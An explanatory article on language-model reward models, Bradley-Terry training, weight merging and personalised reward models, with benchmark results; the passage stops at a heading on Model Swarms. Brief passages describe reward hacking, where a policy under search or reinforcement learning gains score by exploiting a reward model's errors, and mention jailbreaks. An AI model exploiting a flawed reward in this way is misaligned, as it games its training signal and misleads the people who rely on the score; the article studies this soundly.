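# Language models as reward models, and searching model weights to fit diverse human preferences

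## Reward models, model weights and what is being searched

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores after a language model's initial training, in the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model that writes the answers is called the policy. The reward model scores its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N sampling is simpler and doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

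Most current reward models are language models, since judging an answer takes much of the same knowledge as writing one. But people disagree about what makes a good answer. Some readers want two sentences and others want every caveat, so a score averaged over both groups may suit neither. One response is to search for model parameters that fit a particular person or group, usually by combining existing models in different proportions and keeping the combination that scores best. This search requires a score for ranking candidates and a set of parameters to vary.

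### From language model to score

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a scalar reward model, developers typically replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, and then train the network on comparisons: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

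$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. Their difference is 0.8, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, so the probability is about 1/1.45, or 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability. A single score therefore means little on its own, because training constrains only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

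Training minimises $\log(1 + e^{r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})})$, averaged over the comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the answer that scored 1.2, and 1.17 if the annotator chose the other answer. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together, and eventually reverses their order if enough similar labels agree.

An LLM judge is a general language model used without this training. A prompt asks it to rate one answer or, as in the baselines of *RightDiff* (2026), to compare two answers directly. Generative reward models are trained on preference data, like scalar models, but they write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *RRC* (2026) describes a common way to turn that verdict into a number, which is to use the probability of the token that names the preferred answer as the reward.

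The remaining route needs no separate scorer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on comparisons, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, describe it as implicitly recovering the reward function. The recovered reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy after preference training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before it, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt meet. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose training made one answer about 148 times likelier (a log ratio of 5) and another about 20 times less likely (a log ratio of −3). The rewards then differ by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and Bradley-Terry gives 0.69 again.

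Scalar models, judges and implicit rewards differ in how much data and computation they need. A scalar model needs only one pass through the network per answer, but training it can take a great deal of data. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the training set of one leading model at 26 million preference pairs. A judge needs no preference training but has to generate text for every verdict. Comparing all pairs among 16 answers takes 120 verdicts, so during training Jia and colleagues compare each answer with one randomly drawn reference answer, which takes 15. An implicit reward needs no training beyond that of the DPO policy, but scoring each answer takes two passes, one through the trained policy and one through the reference model.

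### Standings on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In all but the last, the model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The scores below come from 2025 and 2026.

| System | Kind | Score | Reported by |
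|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B with generated rubrics | LLM judge | 90.7 | Jia and colleagues |
| Skill-RM on Qwen3.5-27B | LLM judge with checklists and tools | 85.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B, plain prompt | LLM judge | 81.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B with generated rubrics | LLM judge | 75.1 | Jia and colleagues |

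A scalar model with 8 billion parameters outscores much larger judges that work from a plain prompt. The judges that outscore it use written criteria (rubrics) or tools. The description "no judge training" in the top row is slightly generous. Jia and colleagues did not change the judge's weights, but they ran an automated search over the guideline from which the judge writes its rubrics, scoring each version against roughly 2,000 human-labelled comparisons. The same judge scored 85.4 with the unrefined guideline. The small judge's deficit comes mainly from precise instructions, where it scored 26.9%, close to guessing.

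The top two rows call for some caution because both come from the same Alibaba team testing its own systems. The judges in these tables are open-weight models or commercial models from 2024 and 2025, so a newer frontier model might well do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, which collects results for 188 systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated. Implicit rewards are harder to rank. The original *RewardBench* (2024) tested them alongside trained classifiers, but none appears among the leading entries of Malik and colleagues or in the two Alibaba comparisons.

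These scores predict how well a reward model guides best-of-N sampling, but they are much less predictive for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other evaluations, and the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 generally produced final policies that performed about the same. Results dropped sharply, however, when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

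Two 2026 papers found a similar gap for generative reward models. In *RRC*, a generative model ranked answers clearly better than a scalar model trained on the same comparisons from the same 3-billion-parameter base, but it was only marginally better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tracked policies during training, using a reference judge to rate them in Elo points (the chess system). One policy, trained with a reward model that had itself been trained and that reasons before its verdict, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained with the untrained version of the same reward model stood at 542. Searching over weights arguably falls between ranking answers and reinforcement learning, because it selects by score, as best-of-N does, but over many rounds. A high benchmark score is therefore some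 reassurance, but doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well for the search.

### Weights, adapters and averages

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. The Skywork model above has about 8 billion of them. Listed in a fixed order, they are the coordinates of one point, $\theta$, in a space with about 8 billion dimensions. This is called weight space, and each point in it is one full setting of the model's parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and it moves the model from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to a nearby point $\theta_i$. The displacement $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$ is called a task vector, and a model fine-tuned for one domain or one reward is called an expert.

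Moving all 8 billion numbers is expensive. A LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, and together they hold 131,072 trainable numbers, under 1% of the original. An expert can then be a small file that sits on top of a shared base. (Averaging the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately is not the same as averaging their products, which matters for merging adapters.)

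Given two models with the same architecture, linear interpolation walks the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the plain average. A point strictly between the ends need not be a working model, and for two networks trained from separate random starts it usually isn't. A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units shows why. Each unit passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. In network A, the first unit reads input one and adds to the output, while the second reads input two and subtracts from it. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. If we average A and B, both units read a blend of the two inputs, but each output weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every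 input.

Real networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network with $n$ units in each of $k$ hidden layers has $(n!)^k$ orderings of those units that leave the function unchanged. Nothing makes two independent training runs arrive at the same ordering. Models fine-tuned from one base mostly avoid this problem because each unit's role is already set in the base, and fine-tuning adjusts those roles without reordering the units.

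Distance matters too. Song and Zheng give a bound on how much worse the average can be than its two parents:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error that training minimises) and $K$ limits how sharply the loss surface can bend. Halve the distance between the parents and the worst case shrinks to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so siblings tend to sit in the same low-loss basin. For networks from separate starts, there are procedures that match up the hidden units before averaging, and these repair part of the damage.

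Experimental results fit this account. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of two to eight experts, all fine-tuned from versions of Google's PaLM-2 with between 1 and 64 billion parameters. Larger models and experts that started from an instruction-tuned base merged more easily, while the choice among four merging methods made little difference at the largest sizes. These were full fine-tunes of a model family from 2023, so the result applies to today's LoRA adapters only by analogy. A low loss at the midpoint means that the merged model still works on the tasks in question, but it doesn't show that the average of a terse expert and a thorough one writes answers of middling length.

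If averaging works, it gives a cheap way to generate candidates. Starting from the base, add each expert's displacement in some amount:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

When the mixing coefficients $\lambda_i$ sum to one, this is a weighted average of the experts. With ten experts, searching over mixing coefficients means choosing ten numbers instead of 8 billion, but the search can only reach combinations of what the experts already contain.

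### The utility function and the two operations

To choose among candidates, a search needs one number for each whole model. The rule that supplies it is the utility function, $f$. A reward model scores an answer and a utility function scores a model, though the second often uses the first. For instance, let a candidate policy $\theta$ answer 200 prompts and take the mean reward:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{200} \sum_{j=1}^{200} r(x_j, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)$$

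If one candidate averages 0.9 and another 0.6, the search keeps the first. The arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores does not affect this comparison as long as both candidates answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset then adds equally to both means. RLHF maximises the same quantity in expectation. Its algorithms use the reward on each answer to compute how to change the weights, whereas a search can treat $f$ as a black box and use only its value. A utility function need not involve a reward model, and could instead be the share of maths problems a candidate solves.

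Once the score and the weights are separated, two different operations look similar when written down. One changes the weights of the reward model itself. Suppose a hospital has one reward model trained to favour brevity and another trained to favour accuracy, and wants a blend that matches a particular nurse's preferences. Each candidate blend is itself a reward model, and its utility might be the share of the nurse's held-out comparisons that it ranks correctly, so 150 out of 200 gives 0.75. The result is a better reward model, which someone still has to use for best-of-N sampling or policy training before it can improve any answers.

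The other operation freezes the reward model and changes the weights of the policy. Each candidate writes answers, the fixed reward model scores them, and the mean reward is the utility. The resulting model answers users directly and needs no scorer at run time. The nurse's scorer is tested against her own judgements, so every mistake on a held-out comparison lowers its utility. The policy, by contrast, is tested only against the reward model. If a candidate happens to write answers that the reward model wrongly scores too high, its utility rises, and only a judgement from outside the search will reveal the problem.

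The phrase "adapting reward models" covers both operations, mostly because of loose grammar. In the first, the reward model changes. In the second, something else adapts to the reward model, and a researcher who adapts experts to tasks, datasets and reward models can easily drop the "to". The two are also easy to confuse because the same interpolation formula and search procedure can run on either set of weights. For most papers, checking which weights change and which stay frozen is enough to tell them apart. A DPO-trained policy is harder to classify because its weights define both the answers it writes and the implicit reward it assigns, so changing the weights changes both.

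## Learning what a person or a group prefers

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons gives each answer a single score, even where those people disagree. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a short answer to some prompt and 45% prefer a long one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, so training makes the short answer's score higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The gap would also be 0.20 if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer 55% of the time, so the scores don't distinguish disagreement from indifference.

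A policy that only maximises this score always writes the short answer, so 45% of users get the answer they like less. Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The optimal policy then multiplies the starting odds between two answers by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds, the policy writes the short answer 88% of the time for every user, including those who have picked the long answer in every comparison so far.

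### Pooling as a Borda count

The pooled model ranks the majority's choice first when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. They showed that pooling over it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each wins against the others.

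The reason is visible in the training condition. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and suppose the data cover all pairs equally. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each answer $a$ gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s total share of wins, which is its Borda count. If $r(a)$ is higher than $r(c)$, every term on the left is larger for $a$ than for $c$. So the scores must be in the same order as the Borda counts.

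The example can be extended with a rambling answer. The 55% rank the answers short, long, rambling, and the 45% rank them long, rambling, short. The short answer wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the others. The long answer wins 45% against the short one and 100% against the rambling one, an average of 72.5%, so it gets the top score. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for long, 0 for short and −0.99 for rambling, and the model predicts that 63% of people would choose the long answer over the short one, when only 45% would.

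With two answers, pooling produces the systematic bias toward the majority described in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Here, though, adding an answer that nobody ranks first makes the majority lose. The outcome isn't absurd, since the long answer is nobody's last choice and Borda is a respectable rule for combining objectives. But a developer who pools comparisons adopts Borda without deciding to, and the winner depends partly on which other answers were in the data.

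As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version gives each answer a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and another gives it a set of probabilities over fixed score levels. Training still uses ordinary comparisons. The predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that a draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds a draw from $b$'s. In the example, all three percentages fit exactly if the short answer scores +2 with probability 0.55 and −2 with probability 0.45, while the long answer always scores 1 and the rambling one always scores 0.

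The wide spread shows that the short answer is divisive, and a cautious developer can rank answers by a low quantile of their distributions instead of the mean. When Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model became less likely to prefer harmful answers elicited by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. The spread doesn't show which users want short answers, because that requires knowing who made each comparison.

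### Fitting a reward model to one person

One person might supply between four and about a hundred comparisons, far too few to train billions of parameters. The methods below therefore learn most of the model from many people and fit a small part to each user.

The simplest arrangement is a shared basis with personal weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

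All users share the functions $\phi_k$, and only the $K$ weights in $w_u$ are specific to user $u$. In the earlier example of the nurse, suppose one function scores brevity and another scores accuracy. Answer A scores 0.9 on brevity and 0.2 on accuracy, and answer B scores 0.1 and 0.6. With weights of (1, 1), A's weighted score is higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the model predicts a 60% chance that she prefers A. With weights of (0.5, 2), B's is higher by 0.4, and the chance falls to 40%. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the answers' features.

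The methods differ in where the basis comes from. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (PReF), learn basis and weights together from comparisons labelled by user. The decomposed reward models of Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract the main directions of variation from ordinary preference data without user labels. Learned functions don't come with names like "brevity", and a preference that no combination of them expresses is out of reach however many comparisons the user supplies. If each $\phi_k$ is a linear layer on one frozen network, a weighted sum of scores equals the score from a weighted sum of the layers. Choosing $w_u$ is then a small search over the reward model's own weights.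 (Bayesian Pairwise Merging, by contrast, uses comparisons to choose the mixing coefficients of a merged model.)

A latent user variable replaces the list of weights with a learned summary of the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes variational preference learning (VPL), in which an encoder reads a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a vector $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training favours summaries that predict the user's choices and penalises those far from a common prior, which keeps a few odd comparisons from moving $z$ too much. The encoder can summarise a new user's comparisons without further training. However, a short vector may lose detail, or the underlying language model may make little use of it.

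**Meta-learned starting points.** Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the shared basis but also learn the weights $w_0$ from which every user starts. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, splits each training user's comparisons into a small set $S_u$ for adapting and a larger set $Q_u$ for checking, and solves

$$\min_{w_0,\,\phi}\; \sum_u \mathcal{L}_u\big(w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0; S_u);\; Q_u\big)$$

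The inner expression is one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the user's own comparisons. The outer loss measures how well the model predicts that user's choices *after* the step, so training favors starting weights from which one step improves the predictions. Suppose the nurse's weights start at (1, 1) and she picks B, to which the model gave a 40% chance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the step moves her weights to about (0.76, 1.12) and raises B's chance to 46%. The outer loss also counts users more heavily if the adapted model still predicts their choices badly.

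Cai and colleagues tested this on two datasets of people's recorded choices, PRISM and Reddit TLDR. PRISM contains conversations with language models in which participants rated competing responses. After filtering, it had 1,287 users with an average of six dialogues each, and half of each user's data was available for fitting. Reddit TLDR contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts, from 40 annotators with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. To imitate scarce feedback, the researchers used only 100 or 150 of these pairs per training user and 50 per new user. Their model used two basis functions on top of embeddings from a Skywork reward model.

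On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.3% of held-out choices, against 64.4% for a pooled Bradley-Terry model. On Reddit TLDR it reached 69.6% and 69.7% in the two settings, against 67.8% and 68.1%. Part of this small lead comes from better embeddings, because these results used second-generation Skywork embeddings while most baselines used the first generation. With first-generation embeddings, the method scored 64.9% on PRISM and 68.8% and 69.3% on Reddit TLDR, which reduces the gain to about half a point on PRISM and a little over one point on Reddit TLDR.

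None of the older personalised methods beat the pooled model on PRISM. VPL scored 64.3%, LoRe scored 63.0%, and PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of prototype users, scored 61.5%. The fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona in prose from the user's choices and gives it to a language model, tied with the pooled model at 64.4%. LoRe did beat the pooled model on Reddit TLDR, where it had more data per person. Removing the learned starting point from Meta Reward Modeling lowered its PRISM score by 1.7 points, enough to put it below the pooled model.

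The averages also include some very poor fits. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, accuracy was about 38%, which is worse than chance. Some of that must be noise, because each user has only a few test dialogues and selecting the lowest scorers favours users with unlucky results. But it is still a concern for anyone planning to optimise a policy against one individual's score.

Another option is to paste the user's past comparisons into the reward model's input and let it infer the preference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that this works less well than it seems to. They selected correct predictions that should reverse if the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the pasted comparisons were swapped. When they swapped the labels, the models changed their answer just 14% of the time. The comparisons did affect the predictions, and in one case including them raised accuracy on the training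 data from about 48% to 97%. But the models seem to have picked up cues such as the topics of earlier questions and largely missed which answer the user had liked.

Their alternative writes the comparisons into a small part of the network. For each past comparison, let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be the internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected answers. One weight matrix, starting from $W_0$, becomes

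$$W_u = W_0 + \eta \sum_i v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction derived from the layer that outputs the reward. In the simplified case of a single block, a new answer with activation $k$ then gains score in proportion to $\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k$. It gains if it resembles answers the user chose and loses if it resembles answers the user rejected. This is close kin to the shared basis, with activations as the features and the summed differences as the personal weights. Swapping every label flips the sign of the adjustment exactly. In the experiments, the method's predictions reversed 78% of the time. It needs no backpropagation for a new user and ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as pasting in the comparisons.

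With four comparisons per user, the method scored 61.3% on PersonalLLM with a 0.5-billion-parameter base model and 62.5% with a 1-billion-parameter one. Meta Reward Modeling scored 58.2% and 57.4%, pasted comparisons scored 51.1% and 56.0%, and VPL scored 50% with both. All the users in this experiment were simulated.

**Sparse reward experts.** *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward model with 20 scoring layers, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. With ordinary training, the router weights the experts almost equally and they become nearly identical. Three added penalties counter this. The first pushes the router to concentrate on a few experts for each prompt, the second pushes it to use all of them across a batch, and the third discourages experts from agreeing about which answers are better. To fit a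 new preference, the method freezes the experts and updates only the router.

The main test used 50 comparisons for each of seven attributes, such as humour or scientific rigour, in a dataset where the better answer depends on the attribute. The sparse experts' accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, and five comparisons were enough for a gain of 14 points. The same architecture without the penalties gained 9.6 points, and an ensemble of 20 reward models gained 6.0. But when the training data came from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models, the ensemble finished ahead, at 80.0% compared with 79.2% for the sparse experts.

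Attributes are also much easier to fit than people's preferences. An ordinary single-score model picked the more creative answer only 18.5% of the time, so reversing all its choices would have scored 81.5%, well above the 60.2% that the adapted sparse experts reached. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from learning to reverse a general preference, which real users may seldom need. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, the sparse experts gained 2.5 points, while the ordinary experts lost almost a point. Wang, Mu and colleagues also trained policies for two of the attributes. An automated comparison favoured the policy trained with the adapted reward model by 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and by 52.0% to 44.5% on scientific rigour.

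### Real annotators and simulated users

| Data | Source of the preferences | Comparisons for fitting | Pooled model | Personalised model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,287 people | About 3 dialogues each | 64.4% | 64.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 people | 50 to 100 each | 67.8% | 68.8% | Cai and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Mixtures of ten reward models | 4 each | 48.8%, 50.0% | 61.3%, 62.5% | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |
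| UF-P-2 | Two rating dimensions | 4 each | 49.9%, 49.9% | 75.4%, 74.5% | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |
| UF-P-4 | Four rating dimensions | 4 each | 58.4%, 58.5% | 64.0%, 64.6% | Wang, Zhao and colleagues |

(Paired figures are for the two base models. The figures from Cai and colleagues use first-generation Skywork embeddings throughout.)

The pooled model, which knows nothing about the individual, already predicts about two thirds of real annotators' choices, and personalisation adds around a point. On PersonalLLM and UF-P-2 the pooled model is at chance, so nearly everything a model can learn there is specific to individual users. Meta Reward Modeling, which was tested in both settings, beat the pooled model by seven to nine points on PersonalLLM and by half a point on PRISM. The base models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a difference that large is probably due more to the users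 than to the method.

PersonalLLM simulates a user by drawing a set of weights and applying them to the scores of ten existing reward models. The user prefers whichever answer has the higher weighted total. UF-P uses ratings of answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and each type of user cares about exactly one of them. With simulated users, the correct preference is known and new users are easy to create. Researchers can also check that a reversed history implies a reversed choice, which the label-swapping test above requires.

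PersonalLLM can't show whether real people vary in the same way as its simulated users. Whoever draws the weights decides how much the users disagree, so a large gain from personalisation partly reflects that decision. Each user's taste is a weighted sum of fixed scores from ten reward models, which is the form that a shared-basis model assumes. If all ten reward models overrate long answers, so will most of the users, and a taste that none of the ten detects won't occur at all. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, whereas real annotators get tired, change their minds and sometimes apply different standards to a medical question and a poem. Success on PersonalLLM is no evidence that a method can cope with any of this.

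The human datasets have limits too. PRISM and Reddit TLDR record what people chose, but not how often they would make the same choice again. If an annotator would repeat only 75% of her choices, 65% accuracy is closer to the best achievable than it appears. Cai and colleagues also removed PRISM users with fewer than six dialogues and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 labels, so the figures describe the more active participants. They measured only how well the models predicted choices and didn't use any personalised reward model to select answers or train a language model, so it is unknown whether users would notice a one-point gain.

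### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model must rate the first answer higher.

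Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, with 72.4%, 75.9% and 75.5% in the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%, and InternLM2-7B, a much smaller scalar model, between 66% and 75%. With the user's list in its prompt, Gemini scored 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap between 76% and 98% as a failure to infer what individuals want. But in the main comparison the reward models saw only a question and two answers, with no information about the user, so they could be right only where the user's wishes matched general good sense.

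When Ma and colleagues added each user's past questions to the input, the accuracy of general-purpose reward models fell. When they trained a separate model to predict the user's list from those questions, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. So the history contains useful information, but current reward models don't extract it well on their own.

Personalised reward models did no better on this benchmark. On an 8-billion-parameter base and without the user's history, VPL scored 58% to 67%, SynthesizeMe 58% to 62% and PAL about 50%. A plain Bradley-Terry model on a 3-billion-parameter base scored higher than all three, at 69% to 71%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the personalised models, which were designed to learn from a user's choices. Each user in the benchmark has only one question and no past comparisons, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt these models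 to run without that data.

The paired answers also differ in more than how well they meet the user's wishes. Human raters gave the rejected answers about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting those wishes and the chosen ones nearly 4.9, as intended, but they also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general (4.30 against 4.97 on the society questions). A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time, close to the accuracy of several reward models on the arts questions. However, rewording all the answers barely changed the scores of the six scalar models tested, so these models probably don't depend on such cues.

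Ma and colleagues say that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, but the correlations they report could be due to chance. They used each of six scalar reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a half-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. A language model with access to the users' lists graded the results. The rank correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.15 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues reported for RewardBench 2 was based on 113 models.

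InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both downstream tests, but InternLM2-1.8B came last on the benchmark and second in both tests. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, so the evidence for or against the benchmark depends largely on one reward model. The reinforcement learning runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and two of the six trained policies ended up with a lower average grade than the untrained one. One of those two fell from 0.12 to under 0.01 on the arts questions, although its reward model, InternLM2-20B, had scored a respectable 63% on the same questions in the benchmark.

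## Turning preferences into a utility function

The utility function given earlier, the mean reward over 200 prompts, depends on decisions that affect which model wins, including the choice of prompts. Suppose candidate P averages 0.80 on medical questions and 0.50 on casual conversation, while Q averages 0.60 and 0.65. With equal numbers of each, P wins by 0.650 to 0.625. If three quarters of the prompts are casual conversation, Q wins by about 0.64 to 0.58. The mix of prompts determines how much each topic counts, so it should resemble what the person will ask.

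### Averaging depends on the size of the gaps

A monotone change to a reward, such as taking its logarithm, never reverses the order of two scores, so the best answer to any single prompt stays the same. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to match the true reward up to a monotone change, a property they call order consistency. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to one prompt, but not for comparing models by their average score over many prompts, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

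In the example below, the scores are differences from a reference answer to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is again the Bradley-Terry function.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R, raw score | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.00 |
| Model S, raw score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Model R, $\log \sigma$(score) | −0.02 | −0.69 | −0.36 |
| Model S, $\log \sigma$(score) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

On either scale, R gives the better answer to the first prompt and S to the second, but R has the higher mean raw score and S has the higher mean transformed score. The ranking changes because the scores are transformed before they are averaged. A monotone change to $f$ itself, after averaging, would not affect a search that only compares which candidate scored higher.

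The transformation in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and show that the matching utility is the log-probability of being good:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score is essential because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, which no longer cancels after a nonlinear transformation. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a canned refusal. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's answers to the prompt.

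The transformation limits the reward for improving answers that are already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Under a standard setting of the drift penalty, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. A reader would barely notice the difference between these answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. In the researchers' RLHF experiments, a separate evaluator judged the policies trained on the transformed reward to be better at every strength of the drift penalty. The transformation addresses the problem of large gains on easy prompts hiding failures on hard ones. This problem also arises in a search over weights, though the researchers didn't test the transformation there.

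### Rewards in different units

Several rewards also need comparable units before they can be added. Suppose brevity scores typically vary by 0.1 between candidates and accuracy scores by 3. Candidate X scores 0.80 on brevity and 2.0 on accuracy, and Y scores 0.50 and 2.6. Adding the raw scores gives 2.8 for X and 3.1 for Y, so Y wins, although it trails by three typical differences on brevity and leads by only a fifth of one on accuracy. The usual fix is to standardise each reward before adding, replacing $r$ with $(r-\mu)/\sigma_r$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma_r$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation, and X then wins by a wide margin.

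Reinforcement learning has the same problem. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. Developers with several rewards often add them before standardising, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the reward with the largest scale can then dominate. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) standardise each reward before adding, mainly because standardising the total also loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers training signals of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second answer passes one or both. Standardising each reward separately doubles the signals when it passes both. A search over weights avoids this second problem because it doesn't need to standardise the total.

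Standardising, however, treats one standard deviation of brevity as worth one of accuracy, which may not be what anyone wants. If all the candidates are almost equally accurate, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. If a developer recomputes the constants from each new round of candidates, the utility function changes during the search. Computing them once, from the starting experts, prevents this.

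### The utility functions in *Model Swarms*

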